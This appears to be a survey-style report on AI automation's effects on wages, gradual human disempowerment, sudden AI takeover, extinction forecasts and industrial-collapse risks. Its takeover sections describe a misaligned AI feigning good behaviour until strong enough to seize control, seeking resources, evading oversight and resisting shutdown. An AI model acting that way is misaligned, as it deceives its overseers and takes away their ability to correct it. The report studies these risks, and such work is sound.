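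In Korinek and Suh's model, wages in the long run depend mainly on whether the tasks people do have a maximum difficulty. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do steadily more demanding tasks. If there is a maximum difficulty, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever.

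They simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise with it.
- In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
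- In the last scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

The recovery in the last scenario shows that wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, while extra machines make those tasks more valuable. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages collapse if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, even with an endless supply of harder tasks. Wages grow fastest when the rate is 9%. Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that machinery produces half its own value in output every year, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

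The assumption that harder human tasks never run out is unlikely to be literally true, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. Korinek and Suh suggest a more practical interpretation of this assumption, in which society refuses to automate some jobs, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs, which they call "nostalgic jobs", could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible. They also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but would mean giving up a growing share of output.

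Limited natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give its owners 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Extra machines share the same land and minerals, so each adds less output. This version probably exaggerates the problem, because automation is its only technological improvement, and other advances could produce more from the same minerals.

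### Pay after artificial general intelligence

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI already exists. He defines it as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, including physical work through machines. This definition is much broader than the one the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel, which covered only non-physical tasks. Restrepo has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, which he discloses.

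He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work is valued by people, but the economy can grow without it. He suggests it might include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists. As computing power grows without limit, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

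Human labour could stop being needed even though comparative advantage implies that machines and people should each specialise in what they do relatively best. If only people produced food, the food supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and food would become enormously expensive. Owners of computing power would then gain by using some of it to produce food.

Once machines do the bottleneck work, nobody earns more than the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. People doing supplementary work earn less, because otherwise someone would automate it. Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

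Restrepo's figures show how far off this might be. He cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, which is equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion brains would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power. Assuming the total doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years. But machines may need far less computing power than a whole brain to do a job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

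Total wages do not fall in this model. Restrepo argues that any representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least as much outside it. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land, energy or other scarce resources. That is a large exception, because workers could not produce what they did before without enough of those resources.

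The path to this outcome can be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough takes effect immediately. Workers in an occupation whose last task proves hard to automate may earn a large premium for years and then lose it at once. Restrepo's title refers to the end state, in which nobody would miss half of all workers if they stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse without them. People who are no longer needed could lose political influence as well as income.

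### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask how long the economy might take to reach the end state Restrepo describes. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" because these tasks limit total output as the weakest link limits a chain's strength. If software accounted for 2% of spending and suddenly became unlimited, while the amount of every other task stayed the same, output would rise by only about 2% with σ at 0.5.

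Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the American economy have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. They also estimate that 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. This estimate depends on knowing when firms automated each task, and they got the dates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a way of measuring that they describe as "heroic".

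They then simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private sector, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates a weak link with computers that invert matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

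The dates are tentative, and Jones and Tonetti's draft of 29 March 2026 carries a warning that its numbers may change. Earlier that month, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, had quoted the paper as giving very different numbers: output 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because economists expect weak links to be a serious constraint.

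Weak links limit growth but can benefit workers. As long as some essential tasks need people, those people can be very well paid, as in the example where workers did a tenth of the tasks and received more than half the income. However, the model doesn't show that the remaining weak links will be hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace of automation from the past, and AI that learns many kinds of task at once could automate several weak links in the time earlier machines took to automate one.

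### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the task model to the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells the kind of AI whose effects the paper estimates, and its head of economics, Peter McCrory, is one of the five economists who wrote it. They used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's. Korinek and Jones also helped build two of the models above, so similar results from this one are not independent confirmation.

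The model divides workers into two groups, and AI affects only those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62% of workers. Korinek and colleagues calculate the share of work that AI performs by multiplying the share of tasks it can affect by how often people use it for them. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50% of the economy's tasks and people use it for those tasks 60% of the time, so it performs 30% of all tasks, equal to almost half of today's cognitive work.

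| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
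| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group still earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because the economy is much larger. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers would make up their losses. That is roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, and they add that no government has ever made transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

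Even in the extreme scenario, machines are far from replacing most people at work, since 88% of the labour force would still have jobs. But the scenario covers only a few years and assumes no rapid progress in robotics. Electricians and nursing assistants earn a third more in it because machines can't do their work. If robots could do that work, displaced office workers would have no other jobs to move into, and the outcome would be much more like Korinek and Suh's wage collapse.

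The effect on wages also depends on how quickly people can build data centres and other capital. In the extreme scenario, average wages in 2030 are 9.7% higher than they would be without AI. Wages are 9.2% lower if capital is much harder to expand, and 30% higher if investors can supply any amount of capital at the usual return.

Unemployment depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if employers can cut wages immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed, but cognitive workers' wages are 42% lower than they would be without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, unemployment among these workers reaches 24%. Unemployment could therefore stay low even if the value of people's work falls sharply.

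Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%. Most adults have little basis for estimating how much faster AI will make a task, so the results mainly show what the public's expectations would mean for the economy.

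We can't tell from current employment figures which of the three scenarios is right, because the scenarios barely differ before 2028. McCrory says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios are "not predetermined" and that people have some choice over which one happens.

### Why firms may stop at partial automation

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) explains why firms may find it cheaper to automate part of a task than all of it. An AI system gets more accurate with more data, computing power and model size, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Reaching good accuracy can be fairly cheap, but going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more.

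Suppose an insurer pays people $1 million a year to inspect photographs of damaged cars. Suppose also that a system that does 80% of the work costs $100,000 a year, one that does 95% costs $300,000, and one that does all of it costs $2 million. The insurer would save $700,000 a year with the first system and $650,000 with the second, and lose $1 million with the third. It would choose the first and keep some of its inspectors.

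Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. They asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate each task had to be, and estimated how much human time a system would save at each level of accuracy. When every firm has to develop its own system, automation is worth the cost for only about 11% of the pay that goes to these tasks. Most of the savings come from partial automation, which they conclude is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run and not just a stage on the way to full automation.

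But if a hundred insurers share a system and split the costs in the example equally, each pays $1,000, $3,000 or $20,000 a year, and full automation becomes the cheapest choice. Li and colleagues likewise find that sharing makes much more work worth automating, and that firms that adopt a shared system usually leave only a small part of the task to people. Large AI companies already sell the same models to customers across the economy, so the 11% is probably a poor guide to what general-purpose AI will do.

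Many people can still lose their jobs to partial automation, since the insurer that chooses the first system may need only a fifth of its inspectors.

### The assumptions that decide the result

Economists can use all these models to work out what would happen to wages if machines could do every task, but not how likely that is. Korinek and colleagues explicitly attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Anyone who wants the probability that machines will replace human workers has to get it from elsewhere, such as economists' forecasts, and then decide which assumptions to believe.

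One such assumption is how easily tasks substitute for one another. In the example with machines equal to 900 workers and half the tasks automated, workers received 90% of the income because σ was 0.5. If σ is 2, workers receive only 25%, with a wage of 2 out of an output per worker of 8, because buyers use more of what machines make and less of what people make. Korinek and colleagues report that estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, though they and the other economists who rely on weak links choose values well below 1.

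The cost of computing and robots matters most once machines can do everything, because it then sets the maximum wage. If robots were expensive, a cleaner could still earn a decent income for decades after engineers had shown that a robot could clean. In Restrepo's model, computing power never loses its value, because output keeps growing in proportion to it. If extra computing became less and less useful, or if land and energy for it ran short, the maximum wage would keep falling.

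New tasks have protected workers in the past. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, and replaced about half of what machines took over between 1987 and 2017. But Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. If machines could do all of these, they could do the new job as soon as it appeared. So new tasks may only delay a fall in wages.

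That leaves the demand for services that people want from other people. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better doctor because it was a machine. Most parents probably wouldn't. But if customers always spent, say, a fifth of their income on things they would accept only from a person, workers would keep about a fifth of national income however good machines became, and their wages would grow with the economy. People still pay to watch humans play chess, for example, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but very few players make a living from it.

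## Loss of control and extinction, gradual and sudden

Even if machines replaced human workers, people could keep control by owning the machines, taxing them and voting on what they may do. People could lose this control slowly, as institutions stopped needing them, or suddenly, if AI systems seized it. Either loss could lead to human extinction, but people might also survive it.

### How people could lose influence without a revolt

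In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose control even if no machine ever rebelled. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need human workers, soldiers and officials.
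3. As machines take over this work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and machines could pursue those profits more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, a rich company can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If this goes on long enough, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

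Workers spend their wages on food, housing and entertainment, so much of industry produces what they want. If automated companies did the work and bought mostly from one another, output could grow while less and less of it was for people.

Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A government that taxed automated companies and defended itself with automated weapons would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Some oil-rich states already raise most of their money without taxing wages, and give their citizens little say. Norway is an encouraging exception that was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than half a century since. But Norway still needs its workers, so it doesn't show that democracy would survive once a government no longer needed them.

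The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs that stopped people from working or raising children tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. If machines did the work and produced most films, books and political arguments, a belief could spread even while it ruined the people who held it.

### Ownership, votes and advice

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson objects to the economic part of the argument. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He sees no reason why competition would force people to let machines own property, since people can let a machine run a business while still owning it themselves.

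*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses AI agents working through companies with human owners, suggests one possible reason. If such a company did well, its owner might rationally offer the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals. If many owners did this, a lot of wealth could pass to machines without anyone intending it. This is not a forecast, and taxes could limit the transfer.

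Property also depends on a government willing to protect it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have no other income. If nearly everyone lived on dividends or state payments, people would be much more vulnerable to a government that stopped respecting their claims. Davidson accepts that a small number of owners and officials could end up with most of the power. For everyone else, this might feel much like losing control to machines, although some humans would still be in charge.

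*How to Count AIs* also contains the most direct political objection, that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Politicians might similarly still pass the laws while relying on AI systems to draft, explain and carry them out.

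But British kings lost their power partly by force, not just gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. If rulers usually fight to keep real power, voters and politicians might fight too, and a quiet transfer to machines becomes less likely.

Davidson also thinks it would help to have honest AI advisers that are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers or users intend. Leaders of the main governments and AI companies could ask them, "Are we about to lose control?" If so, only a few dozen people would have to reach an agreement, and cooperation would be easier because they would deal with one another repeatedly.

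But a warning doesn't remove the incentive to compete. Two governments could both know an arms race was dangerous and still continue it because each feared falling behind. Advice would also be unequal if a company could afford a much more capable system than the citizen suing it. So advisers would help most if a small group could make binding agreements, and much less if millions of people and companies all had to hold back.

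Davidson adds that handing decisions to machines could be good for people if the machines were aligned and more competent. A patient who lets a doctor choose her treatment hasn't lost control of her life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence. By this standard, the first signs of trouble would be arrangements that people couldn't reverse, such as a power grid no human could operate.

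In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance and including only feedback loops that make the danger worse. He argues that people who saw their influence shrinking would form movements, demand laws and perhaps start serious conflicts. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before the AI arrives. His argument is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but he doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Opponents of AI could also provoke governments into relying on it more for surveillance and policing.

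Jedlička discusses another gradual scenario, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption weaken institutions until society collapses irreversibly, rather than continuing under machine control. An outcome tree that puts replacement and collapse on separate branches should therefore allow for AI as one of the causes of collapse.

### Sudden takeover

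In a sudden takeover, misaligned AI systems seize control before people can stop them. In the usual argument, developers reward a system for good results, but it learns a goal slightly different from the one they intended. If it can plan far ahead, it may work out that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. It may also work out that people would correct it if they noticed the difference, and so behave well until it is strong enough to take control.

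Sienicki and Sienicki stress that none of this requires consciousness or hatred. They also warn against assuming that every capable system must seek power. Whether a system does depends on its goal, what its developers allow it to do, and how well they monitor it. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but has no lasting memory, no money and no access to other computers would have difficulty taking control.

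The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so some of the behaviour in the loss-of-control argument has already occurred.

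In 2023, AI researchers were divided over whether AI systems would act to gain power. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Seeking power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

Employment records could give some warning of gradual disempowerment, which depends on machines taking over work first, but little or no warning of a sudden takeover, which a few very capable systems could attempt while most adults still had jobs. The two routes can also combine, because an AI system could much more easily seize the power grid, the banks or the army if people had already put AI in charge of running them.

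### What AI researchers answered about extinction

The 2023 survey that produced the dates of 2047 and 2116 also included four questions about extinction. Everyone received the general one, in which they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person also received one of the other three.

| Event in the question | Respondents | Share giving at least 10% |
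|---|---|---|
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming HLMI exists at some point | 2,704 | 38% |
| Advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same result | 661 | 51% |
| Advances in AI cause the same result within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

These results don't mean that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, because the last three questions also count permanent disempowerment.

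The answers are also slightly inconsistent. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by advances in AI, so the third event can't be more likely than the second. Yet more respondents gave the third event at least a 10% chance. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could produce a gap of four percentage points, though not often. Mentioning loss of control may also have made the catastrophe seem more likely by giving respondents a concrete story.

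Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner but did not become more pessimistic about it. Between 2022 and 2023, their central estimate of its arrival date moved 13 years earlier, while the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The average probability they gave that outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, but not how likely a gradual loss of influence was. The scenarios closest to such a loss ranked near the bottom, including one in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless and one in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce people's role in decisions. False information and manipulation of public opinion ranked at the top. Still, each scenario drew substantial or extreme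 concern from more than 30% of respondents. The low rankings may partly reflect the thirty-year limit, since many respondents expected full automation much later.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked more precise questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They forecast in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

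One question was how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the median answers:

| Group | Median probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the AI experts' interval is wide, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. All four medians are below 5%, while the medians in the researcher survey were 5% or 10%. One would expect some of this difference, because the tournament asked only about extinction and set a deadline.

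Months of discussion brought the superforecasters and AI experts little closer together, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work with machine-written summaries. If they had disagreed because each group knew things the other didn't, the discussion should have narrowed the gap. They probably differed about something harder to settle with facts, such as how much weight to give a detailed argument about an event that has never happened. A superforecaster who has seen many alarming predictions fail will start from a very low probability, while an AI expert may think those failures are weak evidence about machines more capable than people.

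The two groups were similarly accurate on near-term questions, but that has not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that only 38 of the 172 questions have answers so far. Those 38 cover bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

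The superforecasters' extinction estimate may also be too low, but slow timelines can't explain most of the gap. If they had given artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, as superforecasters did in 2026, and thought that extinction required it, their 0.38% estimate would rise to only about 0.5% if AGI were certain. To reach 3%, they would also have to think extinction was more likely once AGI arrived. Faster progress could lead them to think so, since it leaves less time to make the systems safe, but the 38 resolved questions don't test this.

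### Why p(doom) figures cannot be compared

People in the AI industry often use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios reports that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

In September 2026, Axios listed estimates of the chance of doom from AI: about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gave no number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton described such numbers as wild guesses. In 2024 he had put his personal estimate above 50%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement collects warnings from people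 who signed a statement about the risk of extinction, so it isn't a balanced sample of opinion.

Suppose someone gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, a 5% chance of causing a permanent collapse that some people survive, and a 20% chance of taking control permanently while civilisation continues. Her p(doom) is 5% if doom means extinction, 10% if it includes collapse, and 30% if it also includes loss of control. If she says 30% and another person says 5%, they may agree about the risks and only be defining doom differently.

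In 2023, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the method of training AI from human feedback, estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period at 46%. The 20% figure covers outcomes in which hundreds of millions of people survive, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction.

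In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). This sounds more alarming than his earlier estimates, but we can't calculate how much his estimate changed. He gave no percentage in that statement, and a takeover is not the same as the death of most humans and is only one way the future could be ruined.

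| Forecaster | Event | Deadline or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | If HLMI exists | 5% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
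| Amodei | Catastrophic outcome | None stated | 10–25% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High" |

Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. Someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI exists, but only an even chance that such AI is possible, would put the overall chance at 10%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* adds that a single number doesn't show whether a person thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe or thinks governments could prevent it but won't. A person with the first view would see little point in regulation, while a person with the second might see it as urgent.

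### Estimates from species, inventions and organisations

A forecaster can start from how often similar events have happened, instead of asking people for their opinions. These past events make up a reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several reference classes for superhuman AI, including the arrival of more intelligent species, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and powerful organisations.

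The results depend heavily on which species belong in the class. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out in the tens of thousands of years after humans began to spread across the world. If humans are the only relevant intelligent species, the share of other species that a newcomer eliminates is 50%. But Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven living species of great ape. Counting them reduces the average to about 6%, and counting all 450 or so species of primate reduces it to about 0.1%.

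| Newly intelligent species in the class | Average share of megafauna species eliminated |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| Eight great apes | 6.25% |
| About 450 primates | 0.11% |

The same extinctions therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of 450. Someone worried about AI will say that only humans have the general intelligence that matters. A sceptic can reply that this picks the one primate known to have caused mass extinctions and ignores the others. We can't settle this from the history of extinctions, because the two sides disagree about whether superhuman AI would resemble the first humans or another intelligent primate.

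Freitas-Groff estimates the risk from inventions using a standard statistical method for events that have never happened. It starts by counting half an extinction and half a survival, then adds the actual cases. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). Seven inventions give 6.25%, and 81 give about 0.6%, close to the range he reports for a fifty-year period. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the starting assumption and on how many past inventions count as threatening.

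Combining the classes, he estimates the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control are higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These are expected shares, so 20% could mean that machines will certainly control a fifth of those resources, or that there is a one-in-five chance that they control all of them.

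Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and recommends adjusting the numbers in light of other arguments. Its most useful result is probably that loss of control looks considerably more likely than extinction, since humans have taken land from far more species than they have wiped out. But part of the evidence about control comes from governments and corporations, which are made up of people, so their holding a large share of resources doesn't mean that humans have lost control of those resources.

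### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a project he led at RAND, an American research institute. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for such a scenario in nuclear war, disease and climate change.

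Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. Disease was a more plausible extinction threat, but even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, though the team found that deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

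So the team did not manage to rule extinction out. But Vermeer emphasises that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the necessary weapons, factories or other physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed.

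The last condition links extinction to the replacement of human workers. An AI system that destroyed humanity today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations, mine the fuel and make the spare parts. If machines could do all this work, the system could keep running without people. Full automation would therefore remove one of the main practical obstacles to extinction, although it would not give any machine a reason to destroy humanity.

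The first condition is more debatable. Humans drove many animal species to extinction without aiming to, by hunting them or using the land they lived on. If machines controlled the economy for a long time, they could similarly take the land, water and energy that people need. Vermeer's team studied whether a deliberate attempt could succeed, so their result is little reassurance about this slower process. They also didn't estimate how likely an AI system was to meet the four conditions.

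Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that extinction needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could shut down banks, hospitals or even whole countries is not enough without an explanation of why people would fail to stop the damage, adapt to it or survive somewhere else. Permanent loss of control is easier to argue for in this respect, because it could happen while people remained alive and prosperous.

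### A number for the gradual route

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. He gives a further 50% chance that people survive this stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to machines and then become extinct through pollution, exhausted resources or war. In either case, he expects the last people to die by 2050. The two estimates leave a 15% chance that humanity survives.

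Critch's 50% is in addition to the 35% chance he gives to extinction from sudden loss of control. His numbers therefore imply that if humanity survives the first AGI systems, it still has a 77% chance (50 divided by 65) of dying out within a few decades. He bases the 50% on personal judgement rather than a model. Kulveit and colleagues quote his number, so it shouldn't be counted as a second estimate.

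I find 77% very hard to believe, because people with a strong interest in staying alive would own most companies and run most governments when the process began. They would also have years to notice that food or clean water was becoming scarce. Critch's answer is that industries that need healthy humans, such as medicine, must keep enough economic and political power to protect people. He was building a healthcare company when he wrote this.

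Davidson is far more sceptical. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For illustration, if each of those dangers had a 20% chance, the gradual route would have about a 2% chance. This isn't directly comparable with Critch's 50%, because Davidson's guess covers loss of power with or without extinction, and only in cases where researchers have solved alignment.

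An older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked specialists to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Of the 135 researchers contacted, 75 replied. On average they found the five scenarios about equally likely, with a median probability between 10% and 12.5% for each, but individual answers varied greatly. One scenario resembled gradual disempowerment, in which people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure and slowly lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want. If the total risk of an AI existential catastrophe is 10%, the median answer implies a risk of about 1% from this scenario.

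## Disasters that could shut down industry

Industrial society could also end for reasons other than AI. Researchers have studied five main causes of a global loss of industry: nuclear war, an electromagnetic pulse, an extreme solar storm, a large cyberattack and a severe pandemic. Each could cut off electricity worldwide and return the survivors to something like pre-industrial conditions, at least for a time. One pair of estimates puts the chance between 0.01% and 1% a year, and there is very little evidence to narrow that range.

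### From a blackout to a collapse

Nuclear war would destroy factories and power stations along with the cities around them. Nuclear weapons could also damage industry from a distance. An explosion high in the atmosphere does no immediate harm to people, but it creates an electromagnetic pulse that overloads electronic equipment over a very wide area (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, 2023).

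Solar storms can have a similar effect on power grids. The Sun throws out a cloud of charged particles that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives electric currents through long power lines into transformers, which raise and lower the voltage. During a storm in 1989, equipment meant to protect the transformers blacked out much of Quebec. In *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024), Oughton, Bor and colleagues put the cost of the repairs at only $13.2 million.

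A cyberattack could disable the control computers of many grids at once. A pandemic could shut down a grid without damaging it, if so many people were ill or afraid to go to work that nobody maintained it. Moersdorf and colleagues think this would take a disease much deadlier than COVID-19.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, trace how the failure could spread in the pandemic case. It starts with small blackouts that the remaining staff can't fix quickly. Power supply and demand then get out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and there are too few people to restart them. Phones, the internet, water supplies and the extraction of oil and gas all stop. Without fuel or phones, nobody can deliver the spare parts needed to repair the grid. People in cities run short of food and water,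 and many leave.

*What are cascading disasters?* reports that large power failures happen about once a year somewhere in the world and usually take days or weeks to fix. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure won't necessarily spread between connected systems, because there are also backup systems, emergency services and alternative suppliers. However, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* describes how companies have weakened some of these protections by keeping small stocks and relying on long supply chains.

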